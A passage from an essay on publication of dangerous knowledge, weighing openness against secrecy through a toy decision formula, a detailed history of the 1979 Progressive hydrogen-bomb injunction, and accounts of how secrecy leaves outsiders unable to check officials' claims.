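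History gives some reason to distrust conformity. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, builds on this concession to argue that acting alone has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg. But outsiders can hardly vote on documents they have not seen, and a vote among insiders leaves the decision with the people who already control the information.

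### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Publication can help people who want to cause harm and people who want to prevent it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a paper written for AI researchers, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask which group gains more. How much attackers gain depends on whether they would have acquired the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Defenders' gain depends on the same factors, as well as whether a defence exists and how much it costs to spread.

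Disclosing a software flaw often does more good than harm, because attackers may well find the flaw themselves, programmers can often repair it within weeks, and automatic updates distribute the repair. Locks are harder to fix. When a researcher published a weakness in master-key systems in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the systems. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, because a centrifuge blueprint helps a country make bomb material but does not help anyone build a better shelter.

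Publication makes the most difference to people who can use a discovery but could not have made it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". In 1939 the great powers had physicists who could repeat most of the work, so silence could only delay them, though it could hold back less capable groups for longer. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish, which had influenced Joliot. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want their whole field to make.

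### A simple test

These arguments can be combined in a formula. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Withhold the knowledge at year t while

p × H × (1 − F(t)) > B

Here H is the harm, and p is the chance that publication causes it if adversaries do not already know. F(t) is the chance that they know by year t. B is the benefit of openness, including any help to defenders, in the same units as H. The left side is the expected harm that publication would add.

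Let pH = 20, B = 5 and F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/5), so that adversaries have a 63% chance of knowing after five years and 86% after ten. Secrecy passes the test while e^(−t/5) is greater than 5/20, or until t = 5 × ln 4, about 6.9 years. If the holders of the secret overstate p tenfold, they will put pH at 200, and secrecy will pass until t = 5 × ln 40, about 18.4 years. The public would then lose the benefits of openness for an extra 11.5 years.

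| Change to the example | How long the test favours secrecy |
|---|---|
| None | 6.9 years |
| Holders overstate p tenfold | 18.4 years |
| Holders think adversaries learn half as fast, so F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/10) | 13.9 years |
| Holders count only half the benefit of openness | 10.4 years |
| The harm really is a thousand times greater | 41.5 years |
| F never rises above 60% | No end |

A sound case for secrecy normally weakens with time, because adversaries learn. A committee of seven Manhattan Project scientists, chaired by Richard Tolman, expected this when it advised the army in November 1945. As quoted in Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, the committee saw good reasons to closely control much scientific information if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought the same control would weaken the country "disastrously" over perhaps twenty. In the model, the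 weakening case for secrecy means that B grows. If B grows by 5% a year, the 6.9 years shrink to about 5.5.

How long secrecy is justified also depends on estimates that only people who hold the secret can make. Judging p requires having seen the secret, and judging F requires intelligence about adversaries, which is usually secret too. An outsider who works out the secret from public sources has evidence that F is high, but no official is allowed to confirm it.

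People who hold dangerous secrets do not always exaggerate the danger of releasing them. Tolman's committee included Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, who had helped to build the bomb, and it recommended releasing a good deal of information. The rules for Smyth's official history contained a rough test of F. Information with a real bearing on bomb production could appear only if about 15 competent scientists could have discovered it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. Outsiders could read that rule but could not check how officials applied it to facts that stayed secret.

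### Where the test is weak

The test is harder to apply when H is catastrophic. Bostrom argues that even very unlikely risks of human extinction deserve substantial concern. In the example, pH would still be 20 if the harm were a million units and the chance 1 in 50,000. The tenfold error would then be the difference between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 5,000, and no track record could show which was right. Publication is also irreversible, which is a good reason to wait when the stakes are high. Judge Robert Warren relied on a similar "disparity of risk" when he ruled against *The Progressive* in 1979.

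However, secrecy can itself carry catastrophic risks. Vannevar Bush, who had led the government's wartime research, told President Truman in September 1945 that "a secret race on atomic bombs can lead to a very unhappy world". He wanted to exchange scientific knowledge with the Soviet Union as a step towards international control. If he was right, avoiding an arms race belongs in B, which may be as large as the harm on the other side.

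Smaller benefits of openness are hard to count because nobody knows which discoveries or corrections secrecy has prevented. Shevlane and Dafoe leave economic growth, scientific progress and civilian control outside the scope of their analysis, and warn that their framework alone cannot settle what to publish. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, another chapter of Quist's textbook, gives an example from 1912 and 1913, when the British navy chose an inferior system for aiming its guns, largely because it made the choice in secret. The mistake hurt the navy at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. An official estimating B in 1912 would have had no reason to include that loss.

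The test may also justify secrecy indefinitely if F stays low. Shevlane and Dafoe describe an "Einstein case", in which only a handful of the world's best scientists could make the discovery. F can also be high for one adversary and low for others. A rival state may have learned a weapon design long ago while terrorist groups have not, so there is still a reason to keep it secret. In either case, a time limit could release knowledge that is still dangerous.

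But F may be low partly because of the secrecy itself. When four companies gave up centrifuge research at the Atomic Energy Commission's request, adversaries had fewer people to learn from, but the Commission also had fewer qualified critics. Bush had told Truman in 1945 that the United States could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists.

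## The Progressive case of 1979

In 1950 *Scientific American* cut an article on the hydrogen bomb at the Atomic Energy Commission's request. In 1979 the Department of Energy made a similar request to *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. The editors refused, the government sued, and a federal judge had to decide whether an outsider's own account of the bomb could be a state secret.

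### How Morland wrote the article

In 1978 the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, and its managing editor, Sam Day, commissioned Howard Morland to write an article on the secrecy around nuclear weapons production. Morland was a freelance writer and former Air Force captain who had studied economics and taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. That October he got Congressman Ronald Dellums to send the Energy Department a list of questions about plutonium production, and the department classified the questions.

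For six months Morland read encyclopedias and the *Congressional Record*, toured weapons plants with the department's permission, and interviewed officials and scientists, usually telling them what he was working on. He had no clearance and had never had access to classified weapons documents. He drew diagrams of how the bomb might work, asked knowledgeable people whether the diagrams were accurate, and worked by elimination. His sources included people who knew the answer, and some of them may have let classified hints slip.

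Day sent a draft to four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, a government-funded laboratory near Chicago that does not design weapons. All four later helped the defence. In *Born Secret*, their book on the case, DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) recall that the draft contained serious technical errors and none of the quantities a designer would need. They thought only a large, advanced nation could build a bomb starting from it, and only by spending billions of dollars. But they admit that it contained a couple of ideas that had not occurred to them, although they had never tried to work out how to design such a weapon.

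One of the four, George Stanford, warned Day that publication might take away some of the bomb's mystique and so prompt research that nobody would otherwise have begun. Day answered that mystique did not deter governments with the industry and the will to build hydrogen bombs. In his view it mainly kept the public ignorant and left vested interests free to continue the arms race.

A graduate student passed another draft to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rathjens urged the magazine not to print it and, when the editors disagreed, sent it to the Energy Department. On 27 February 1979 the magazine delivered its own copy to the department. In an accompanying letter, Day asked officials to verify its technical accuracy.

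### From a request for checking to an injunction

Officials telephoned on 1 March to say that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data. The next day they met the magazine's representatives and offered to help rewrite the secret passages, about a fifth of the text. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer told them that the magazine would publish the article unless a court stopped it. The government sued the following day.

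According to DeVolpi and colleagues, the government argued that its own warning had given the editors "reason to believe" that publication would do harm, as the Atomic Energy Act required. On this argument, a writer who asks officials to check an article can become liable because of their answer.

The only federal judge in Madison withdrew because he was a friend of the magazine, and the case went to Judge Robert Warren in Milwaukee. On 9 March Warren issued a temporary restraining order. He said he would want to think long and hard before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, then the dictator of Uganda.

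Much of the press was uneasy about defending the magazine. The *Washington Post* advised it not to publish, and the *New York Times* called a week or two of restraint tolerable. James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Energy, telephoned editors at leading newspapers to argue the government's case. When one asked whether he was worried about the precedent or the article itself, he said he was worried about both and that "either would be sufficient."

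At the hearing on 26 March, Warren said he was prepared to grant a preliminary injunction, which would block publication until a final decision. First he gave the parties until two o'clock that afternoon to consider mediation. Each side would nominate two senior weapons scientists and two media representatives. Warren would choose two people from each group and add a lawyer or retired judge as chair. The five mediators would need clearances and would report within ten days on which passages to delete. The parties did not agree, and he issued the injunction.

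### The government's case

Three days before the hearing, the media lawyer Goodale (1979), in his column *'Born Classified'*, called the government's born-secret theory unique because it required neither a leak nor an act of classification. Government lawyers maintained that the *Progressive* article contained a core of previously unpublished information. They also argued that public facts can become secret when someone combines them. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) summarised this second claim as allowing officials to censor public-domain material if it becomes dangerous when "drawn together, synthesized and collated".

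Publications that contain one correct account and several wrong ones are of limited use to a reader who cannot tell them apart. The government's technical witnesses said that the open literature suggested several possible designs but nowhere correctly described the type the United States used. Rathjens had for years challenged his graduate students to produce a workable design, and none had succeeded. Warren gave the example of the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, which few others who saw the picture could have done.

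The government's most impressive witness was Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate whose article *Scientific American* had cut in 1950. Bethe said that Morland's account described the weapon's essential design and operation. He did not believe that its concepts appeared in the public literature or that scientists outside government weapons programmes knew them. He said that working them out from public sources would take "extensive analysis and creativity", and that publication would substantially speed up other countries' programmes. In a later affidavit, which the court at first kept secret, he added that foreign scientists would be more likely to notice such an article in a serious magazine than in a daily newspaper. Bostrom would call this an attention hazard.

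The danger was that the article might help a medium-sized nation develop a hydrogen bomb faster by avoiding dead ends. Nobody claimed that a terrorist could build one from the article, and Warren accepted that a country would need a large, sophisticated industry and a team of imaginative scientists. Only five countries had the bomb more than 25 years after the first American test, which suggested that it was hard to develop. Warren also recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had left a basic step out of their equation for a chain reaction, and that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

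If one such hint could save a country a year or more, withholding it would give diplomats that much more time to prevent the spread of the bomb. The United States had also promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to help other countries get nuclear weapons.

Some prominent defenders of the press agreed that bomb designs should be treated differently from other secrets. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. During that case, the constitutional scholar Alexander Bickel said he would draw the line at the hydrogen bomb. Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the papers, told Morland that weapon designs should stay secret.

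### The magazine's case

The defence answered that the supposed secrets were already public. Theodore Postol, one of the Argonne physicists, had no experience of weapons research. He testified that any competent physicist could reach Morland's conclusions within hours by studying a diagram in the *Encyclopedia Americana*. Edward Teller, a leading developer of the hydrogen bomb, had supplied the diagram. Seven other physicists backed Postol in nearly identical statements. Ray Kidder, a senior nuclear weapons physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, said that statements by the government's main technical witness were misleading and partly wrong.

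The magazine's lawyers answered the claim about combined facts by citing the appeals judge Learned Hand. He had held in an earlier espionage case that merely condensing and rearranging public information does not give a foreign country a forbidden advantage.

Kidder and Bethe continued the argument by letter. In May 1979 Kidder wrote that a systematic literature search was certain to find the relevant articles, and that a foreign study group was certain to deduce the secret after laying them side by side. Bethe replied that they disagreed about whether to consider the articles "independently, or collected together". In terms of the earlier test for secrecy, they were estimating F, the chance that adversaries know the secret or soon will. Kidder thought this was near certain for any country that looked, while Bethe thought that collecting and interpreting the articles was most of the work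 of learning the secret.

Kidder's argument is stronger for the countries most able to build the weapon. A state with a bomb programme can pay physicists to search libraries full time, and Morland, who had taken only a few science courses, needed just six months. He told the court that a better-qualified person working for a foreign government could have asked better questions and got answers faster. Bethe's argument applies best to a country with enough industry to use the concepts but too few specialists to work them out quickly. No evidence released from the case shows how many such countries there were. A State Department official gave the court an intelligence assessment of countries that might seek the weapon, but it was classified.

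Morland and Knoll also argued that secrecy was the subject of the article. Morland quoted Robert Oppenheimer's remark that no responsible person will hazard an opinion where he believes that somebody else knows the truth. Morland concluded that officials could silence critics with only the appearance of a monopoly on information. To show that the appearance was false, he had to describe the secret correctly. A vague article would have left readers with only his word that an outsider could discover it.

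Knoll told the court that secrecy denied the public the information it needed to judge environmental protection, workers' safety, arms control and federal spending. He was "totally convinced" that publication would benefit the country by showing that its security rested on open debate.

The Argonne physicists did not accept all of this. They thought Morland could have argued against secrecy with much less detail about the bomb, and they did not want to abolish classification. They also disputed Knoll's claim that no secret was left, pointing out that the article contained concepts but not the detailed test data a designer would need.

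### Disparity of risk

Warren weighed two possible mistakes. If he wrongly ruled against the magazine, he would seriously infringe its freedom to publish and the public's right to know. If he wrongly ruled against the government, he could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". A later court could correct the first mistake, but no one could reverse the deaths caused by the second. He called this difference the "disparity of risk".

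The reasoning is partly sound, since nobody can reverse publication. But judging the risk requires an estimate of how much publication would increase the probability of a catastrophe, as well as how large the catastrophe would be. The article could contribute to annihilation only if a country learned something from it that it would not otherwise have learned in time, built the weapon sooner as a result, and then became involved in a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened.

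Suppose, for illustration, that the article had a 1 in 100 chance of speeding up some country's bomb, and that the earlier bomb would add a 1 in 1,000 chance of a war killing 100 million people. Publication would then add a 1 in 100,000 chance of that war, or 1,000 expected deaths. If each of the first two probabilities were ten times smaller, the expected deaths would fall to 10. Warren did not estimate either probability, and wrote that only time could show whether the choice was really between life and a free press.

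An injunction could also carry a catastrophic risk if the secrecy it protects makes nuclear war more likely. DeVolpi and colleagues point to the American decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission opposed it in a secret report, and some of them wrote that the country had a unique chance to set limits on war. The government did not declassify the report until 1974. Nobody knows whether a public debate in 1949 would have changed anything, but in his comparison Warren counted the danger of war only as a risk of publishing.

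The Supreme Court's standard was meant to keep judges from acting on remote dangers. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government must show that disclosure "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Warren cited Stewart, but wrote that the "likelihood" of such injury would justify an injunction. The *New York Times* and other newspapers pointed out the change in their brief to the appeals court.

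Warren's findings of fact have the same weakness. He concluded that publication "will result" in direct and immediate damage, but he based this on findings that the article "could" help a country move faster. James Oakes, a federal appeals judge who had voted for the *New York Times* in the Pentagon Papers case, criticised this gap in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint Since the Pentagon Papers* (1982). He argued that speculative harm cannot justify a prior restraint under that precedent. He predicted that judges who used Warren's test would always err on the side of restraint if the possible disaster was great enough, whether the article was about nuclear weapons, genetic engineering or germ warfare.

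Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers from the magazine's article in three ways. The Papers were historical, the government had not shown how they affected national security beyond some embarrassment, and no statute had authorised an injunction against them. The first two differences are substantial, since a bomb design keeps its military value longer than a diplomatic cable. The third matters only if Congress can lower the constitutional standard by passing a law, which the magazine denied.

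### What the public needed to know

Warren found "no plausible reason" why the public needed technical details of the hydrogen bomb for an informed debate. The Federation of American Scientists, an arms-control group whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates, had told him much the same. Its director, Jeremy Stone, who had not read Morland's article, said that not knowing how the bomb was built did not hamper supporters of a ban on nuclear tests.

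DeVolpi and colleagues thought Stone's claim contradicted his own group's practice. When the Federation spoke on technical questions, it relied on advisers such as Bethe and Rathjens, who had access to classified information. Supporters of the test ban did not need the details themselves because some of their experts already had them.

The test-ban debate also showed how officials could use technical claims that outsiders could not check. In 1977 or 1978, Schlesinger and the directors of the two weapons laboratories tried to talk President Carter out of seeking a ban, partly by arguing that some tests were needed to maintain confidence in existing weapons. Three retired or consulting weapons scientists publicly disputed that claim. A laboratory official defended it partly by citing materials whose identity was classified. Schlesinger and one of the directors later swore that Morland's article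 would damage the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

None of this shows that voters needed Morland's diagrams. The dispute over testing was mainly about whether old warheads remain reliable, and his article would not have told readers that. Gerald Marsh, another of the Argonne physicists, even told the court that he generally agreed with Warren's finding, but denied that the article contained such details. The finding is a weaker answer to Morland's main argument. Readers who wanted to know whether the government was guarding a real secret needed to see what an outsider could discover, and the injunction removed that evidence.

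The magazine also argued that judges should not decide what the press needs to print. If they did, a publisher would have to justify each fact in advance to a judge who might disagree about what matters.

### Why Warren refused expert help

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which supported the magazine, asked Warren to appoint independent experts to advise him. Marsh, Stanford and Alexander DeVolpi, all of whom had clearances but had seen no secret data on hydrogen bombs, supported the idea. The government opposed it, arguing that the dispute was "not factual but judgmental". Warren decided that a panel would only add to the opinions he had already received.

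He had some reason to think so. Distinguished physicists had sworn to opposite conclusions, and he wrote that "many wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals" could disagree completely. Independent experts would have needed clearances, and the people who knew most about the bomb had worked for the government's weapons programme.

Part of the dispute was factual, and a panel could have searched published sources for the article's concepts. Warren instead found that the article contained concepts that were not in the public realm. DeVolpi and colleagues trace his wording to the affidavit of Jack Rosengren, the government consultant whose statements Kidder had disputed. Warren also decided without live testimony, so neither side could cross-examine the other's witnesses. Oakes thought Warren should not have granted the injunction on affidavits and documents alone. In the Pentagon Papers case,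 the trial judge had heard officials testify behind closed doors and had still ruled for the newspaper.

The *New York Times*, which had accepted the temporary order, now concluded that Warren had deferred to eminent witnesses because he felt too ignorant to dispute their policy judgments. Warren had read the affidavits closely and gave his own reasons. But he had few ways to decide which physicists were right, and he had turned down the one proposal that might have given him more.

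### A trial the defendants could not follow

On 14 March Warren placed the sensitive affidavits and briefs under a protective order, and the government decided what the public could read. The magazine's lawyers obtained clearances to see the secret evidence. Morland and the editors refused clearances because the nondisclosure agreements would have restricted what they could publish. The lawyers attended closed hearings but could not tell their clients what happened there.

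The restrictions also applied to the defence's own papers. The government cut large parts of the magazine's appeal brief, so the editors could not read all of their own lawyers' arguments. Officials censored an answer that an undergraduate at the University of Alabama had given when Morland asked an audience how the bomb worked. When the defence listed published works to show that the concepts were public, officials deleted most of the names. The court sealed much of an affidavit in which Marsh compared Morland's article with stories already printed in newspapers, including the *Milwaukee Sentinel*.

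Officials sometimes censored carelessly. They divided Postol's testimony into a public affidavit and a secret one, and later released a redacted version of the secret one that omitted the page numbers from its references. The public affidavit had the same references attached with their page numbers, so anyone who compared the two could see which pages the government thought sensitive.

The most damaging accusation against Morland came in a secret affidavit, in which Rosengren and a colleague claimed that he must have had extensive guidance from someone with access to classified designs. If so, he had not shown that an outsider could find the secret alone. Morland learned of the charge and denied it, but he had not seen the affidavit and could not answer its evidence point by point. DeVolpi and colleagues later studied the government's analysis and found nothing to justify the accusation,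 and the government never prosecuted anyone for helping him.

The government had a real reason to keep its evidence from the defendants. Its witnesses identified errors in Morland's article, so their affidavits were more informative than the article itself. To prove that his description was dangerous, officials had to say how much of it was right. They conceded in a secret memorandum that bringing the suit had confirmed the disputed material was "essentially correct".

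The four Argonne physicists thought that officials had given away too much in public as well. In April 1979 they wrote to Senator John Glenn, whose subcommittee dealt with nuclear proliferation, to complain that government affidavits had confirmed that Morland's description was broadly accurate. No one could have deduced this from public information. After some weeks the subcommittee sent the letter to the Energy Department for comment. The department classified it, so officials accused of a security breach were able to declare the accusation secret. The *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, printed the letter in June in defiance of a court order.

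### Reports on the open shelves

In the spring Dimitri Rotow, a researcher for the ACLU, found a secret 1956 weapons-test report on the open shelves of the public library at Los Alamos. Officials had declassified it by mistake. A similar report from 1958 had been available there too, and the government admitted that this later report revealed the three concepts it was trying to suppress. Marsh told the court that the 1956 report contained everything accurate in Morland's article and went much further. The government replied that the article explained several points more clearly.

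The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction. *Memorandum and Order* (Warren) records that he heard the argument in closed court on 12 June. He refused three days later. The public part of his decision was a single page, and his reasons were in a secret appendix that Morland and the editors could not read.

The appendix, since declassified, shows that he had narrowed his earlier findings. He now said that two of the three concepts might already have been public when he issued the injunction, but that the third had not been. The reports did not change his mind, because he held that an official's mistake does not put a document in the public domain.

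This was consistent with classification law, since information can stay legally secret after it leaks. But the injunction depended on the harm that publication would do, which depended partly on who had already read the reports, regardless of how they reached the shelves. DeVolpi testified that foreign visitors attending a meeting in the library building could easily have walked in and copied them. Nobody knows whether any did. If a foreign programme had found the reports, suppressing Morland's article would have kept the information mainly from Americans.

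### Hansen's letter and the government's withdrawal

The appeals court declined to speed up the case and heard the appeal only in mid-September. By then the government had added the argument that the First Amendment does not protect technical data because such data is not essential to the exposition of ideas. This alarmed newspapers that had at first stayed out of the case. The *Chicago Tribune* replied that in a technological age many public dangers involve technical disputes.

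Charles Hansen, a computer programmer from Mountain View, California, then made the case pointless. He collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby and had run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public sources, which the first entrant whose design the Energy Department classified would win. On 27 August he sent Senator Charles Percy a long letter containing his own reconstruction of the bomb's design. It was less accurate than the one in Morland's article, which Hansen had not seen. He also asked why the government had not prosecuted prominent scientists who, he claimed, had disclosed secrets. Some of his accusations were mistaken.

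The department classified the letter and obtained an order stopping the *Daily Californian* from printing it. But Hansen had sent copies to several newspapers, and on 16 September the *Madison Press Connection* published it. The next day the government announced that it was dropping its case against *The Progressive* because the letter had made the information public.

Knoll told The Harvard Crimson (*Government Gives Up Efforts to Suppress*) that his only regret was that the government had taken six months to end a case it should never have brought. By then the magazine had spent $150,000 on legal costs, with more bills to come. It printed Morland's article in its November issue.

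DeVolpi and colleagues suspected that Hansen's letter came as a relief to officials. The government's evidence was in doubt by September, and the letter let it withdraw before the appeals court could rule against the born-secret doctrine. Meanwhile, some officials suspected scientists at Argonne and Livermore of leaking secrets, and the Justice Department opened a criminal inquiry. In September 1980 the department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

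### What followed

On 1 October 1979, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeals in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* without deciding the issues, so no higher court ruled on whether the government may restrain publication of private ideas about nuclear weapons, whether public facts can become Restricted Data when combined, or whether the First Amendment protects technical information. Judge Warren's opinion binds no other court, though lawyers can cite it as an example of a judge restraining publication. Subcommittees of both houses of Congress held hearings, but Congress left the Atomic Energy Act unchanged.

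The government had predicted that publication would help hydrogen bombs spread, and later events have not clearly confirmed this. Whether any country has developed one since 1979 is disputed. No obvious wave of new hydrogen bombs followed, which is evidence against the more alarming predictions but does not show that the article was harmless. A country might have saved a few months without anyone outside noticing, and many countries that could have built the weapon had other reasons not to. Hansen's letter appeared first, so any effect of Morland's article is also hard to separate from the letter's.

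Libya's purchase of a workable bomb design is the clearest later case of a design reaching a new country. A speaker noted the purchase at an anniversary conference on the case, in remarks published as the Wisconsin Project's *Seminal Issues as Viewed through the Lens of The Progressive Case*. The speaker thought that the problem was now to keep such information from getting out, and that the press was essential for pressing governments to do this better. The buyer of a design would also not have to wonder whether an amateur had guessed right.

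Legal criticism of the ruling has centred on Oakes's complaint that Warren accepted speculative harm. Much of the other writing comes from people who took part in the case. The Cardozo Law Review symposium *Weapons of Mass Destruction, National Security, and a Free Pass* (2005) included pieces by Kidder and Morland, and the Argonne physicists had been defence witnesses. Their involvement is a reason for some caution about their judgment that the government exaggerated, although the reports at Los Alamos support it and the government admitted what one of those reports revealed.

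Historians have also asked whether the lawsuit did more than the article to reveal the secret. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, lists this among the puzzles the case exposed. Morland's description was one amateur's guess before March 1979, and the Argonne physicists who reviewed it could not tell how close it was to a real weapon. Foreign governments had much better reason to believe it after cabinet secretaries and the directors of the weapons laboratories had sworn that it was accurate enough to be dangerous.

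## How secrecy leaves outsiders unable to judge or replace insiders

People inside the weapons programme knew how closely Morland's diagrams matched a real warhead, but the law forbade them to tell the four Argonne physicists.

The German sociologist Max Weber described the general problem in *Economy and Society*, published in 1922 after his death. He argued that every bureaucracy tries to strengthen its position by hiding what it knows and intends. Officials have both technical training and knowledge that comes only from the files, so a minister or parliament without those files faces them as an amateur faces an expert. Weber accepted that governments need some secrecy against rivals, for instance in diplomacy and war, but he thought officials defended it well beyond those areas. He expected only private business to counter officials' advantage, because firms often know their trade better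 than the officials who regulate them. In nuclear technology even that check was weak, as the four companies that gave up centrifuge research showed.

### Control of access

Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos during the war and afterwards chaired the General Advisory Committee, the panel of scientists that advised the Commission. *In the matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Phippen, 2023) traces his fall to a feud with Lewis Strauss. Strauss opposed exporting radioactive isotopes because he thought they had military value. Oppenheimer told Congress that the isotopes were less important than electronic devices but more important than vitamins. Strauss also wanted the hydrogen bomb, which Oppenheimer opposed.

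Strauss became chairman of the Commission in 1953, and that December it suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. Oppenheimer could have resigned but chose a hearing, which lasted four weeks in the spring of 1954. His lawyer never received a clearance, so the defence could not see much of the evidence. The FBI, which Strauss had contacted, illegally tapped Oppenheimer's calls with the lawyer.

The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) framed the issue as whether national security warranted Oppenheimer's continued access to Restricted Data. The hearing board had found no evidence that he was a spy and had credited him with an unusual ability to keep vital secrets. It still voted two to one against him, partly because his opposition to the hydrogen bomb had discouraged other scientists from working on it. The commissioners then ruled against him four to one, and the majority cited his communist associations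 and false statements he admitted making to security officers during the war. The dissenter, Henry Smyth, had written the official history of the bomb project. He wrote in an opinion issued with the decision that he was confident Oppenheimer would keep every secret, and he noted that "powerful personal enemies" had helped the investigators.

When Oppenheimer lost his security clearance, he immediately lost his standing to advise, and his knowledge gradually became outdated as the field advanced without him. At Los Alamos, 494 scientists signed a petition warning that the decision to revoke his clearance would make it harder to recruit talented people, but the petition had no effect. The Energy Department annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death, citing the bias and unfairness of the process.

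The sociologist Edward Shils's *The Torment of Secrecy* (1956) is about the loyalty investigations of those years. Shils distinguished secrecy that protects useful military facts from secrecy that has become a symbol. He argued that Americans had come to fear both secrets and the people who held them, and so demanded ever more proof that those people were loyal. In Shils's terms, Oppenheimer's hearing tested his allegiance more than his discretion, since the board thought he could keep secrets and excluded him anyway.

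A senior official can restore access as easily as take it away. In the early 1990s Alexander DeVolpi, one of the Argonne physicists, revised two encyclopedia entries on nuclear weapons. Knoll writes in *Sending a signal* that reviewers demanded he delete passages they had cleared ten years earlier. When DeVolpi showed them the old manuscript with its official stamp, they confiscated it, seized his computer and revoked his clearance. Hazel O'Leary, the Secretary of Energy, telephoned him at home and promised to reverse all this. He got back the computer and the clearance, but this remedy depended on who was Secretary. Knoll, a friend of DeVolpi's and an old opponent of the department, nevertheless gave O'Leary full credit.

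### "If you knew what we know"

Officials often tell critics who lack access to the evidence that they would agree if they had seen it. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* gives an example from 1984, when President Reagan signed a directive that would have given the Defense Department control over some unclassified information in civilian databases. The man who was reportedly its main author justified it by citing the threat from hostile foreign agencies. "I can't reveal the particulars of that threat," he added, "but it is expanding daily."

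An official's claim that secret evidence supports the government tells outsiders very little, because a bluffing official could say the same thing, but it may still be true. In the 1960 presidential election, John F. Kennedy's campaign alleged that the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in missiles. Secret flights over Soviet territory had produced evidence against this "missile gap", but Richard Nixon, the candidate of the party in office, could not reveal it, and Kennedy won very narrowly. Voters who doubted the government on this point were wrong and had no way to find out. Secrecy does not always help the people in power. In this case, it protected the intelligence agencies' methods but harmed the elected officials they served.

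In *Secrecy: The American Experience* (1998), Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had chaired a government commission on secrecy, explained why outsiders find it hard to contest insiders' claims by treating secrecy as a form of regulation. The government publishes ordinary regulations because they concern how citizens behave, but secrecy regulates what citizens may know, and the government does not tell them what they are missing. A factory owner who dislikes a pollution rule can read it, add up its costs and complain to Congress, but someone harmed by a secret may never learn that it exists.

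Moynihan also thought that agencies hoard secrets as assets and trade them with one another, which can turn even a president into an outsider. He inferred from an FBI memorandum that the Army had not told President Truman it was decoding Soviet intelligence cables. Historians disagree about how much Truman knew.

### Critics who know but cannot argue in public

Some critics have all the access they need. In the General Advisory Committee's secret report against the hydrogen bomb, written soon after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, Harvard president James Conant and several others warned that the weapon would have no inherent limit to its destructive power. They thought America's stock of atomic bombs would be a sufficient answer to a Soviet hydrogen bomb. In a separate statement, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

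In November 1949 a senator let slip on television that the government was considering a bigger bomb. Newspaper readers learned of the project, but they could not read why the government's scientific advisers opposed it. Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950.

DeVolpi and colleagues argue that an open debate might have delayed the fusion weapon without endangering the country. The government justified secrecy by assuming that Soviet scientists would not think of such a weapon unless Americans mentioned it, although physicists everywhere knew that fusion powers the stars. Soviet scientists had already begun their own research. This supports the view that secrecy protected little, but it also weakens DeVolpi and colleagues' claim that the United States missed a chance for an international ban, because nobody knows whether Stalin would have stopped.

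The political scientist Robert Dahl opposed leaving decisions about nuclear weapons to insiders. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he argued that Americans had in effect accepted "guardianship", or rule by a specially qualified minority, for these weapons. Guardians would need to understand the right ends, be disposed to pursue them, and know the technical means. Dahl thought specialists had an advantage only in technical knowledge. Even that advantage is limited, because nuclear strategy depends on guesses about how governments behave in a crisis, which no technical training covers.

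Any citizen could have weighed Fermi and Rabi's moral objection without secret data. But to judge Conant's argument that atomic bombs were enough to deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb, a citizen would have wanted to know how many atomic bombs the United States had, and that number was secret.

Insiders who disagree with their own laboratory face similar limits. Hugh DeWitt, a theoretical physicist at Lawrence Livermore for more than 39 years, gave an affidavit supporting the magazine in the *Progressive* case. *Hugh Edgar DeWitt* (2014), an obituary by Gould and four other physicists, reports that he "paid a heavy price" at the laboratory for this and other public stands, but does not specify the price. The five were his friends and colleagues, and one had also been a defence witness. DeWitt stayed at the laboratory until he retired in 1996, and then kept a visiting position.

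DeWitt's later dispute was over the X-ray laser, a proposed weapon that would use a nuclear explosion to power beams against Soviet missiles. According to Gould, scientists knew by April 1984 that the sensors that had seemed to confirm the laser effect were not working properly, but enthusiastic claims about the weapon continued until 1987. DeWitt made sure government officials heard about the problem.

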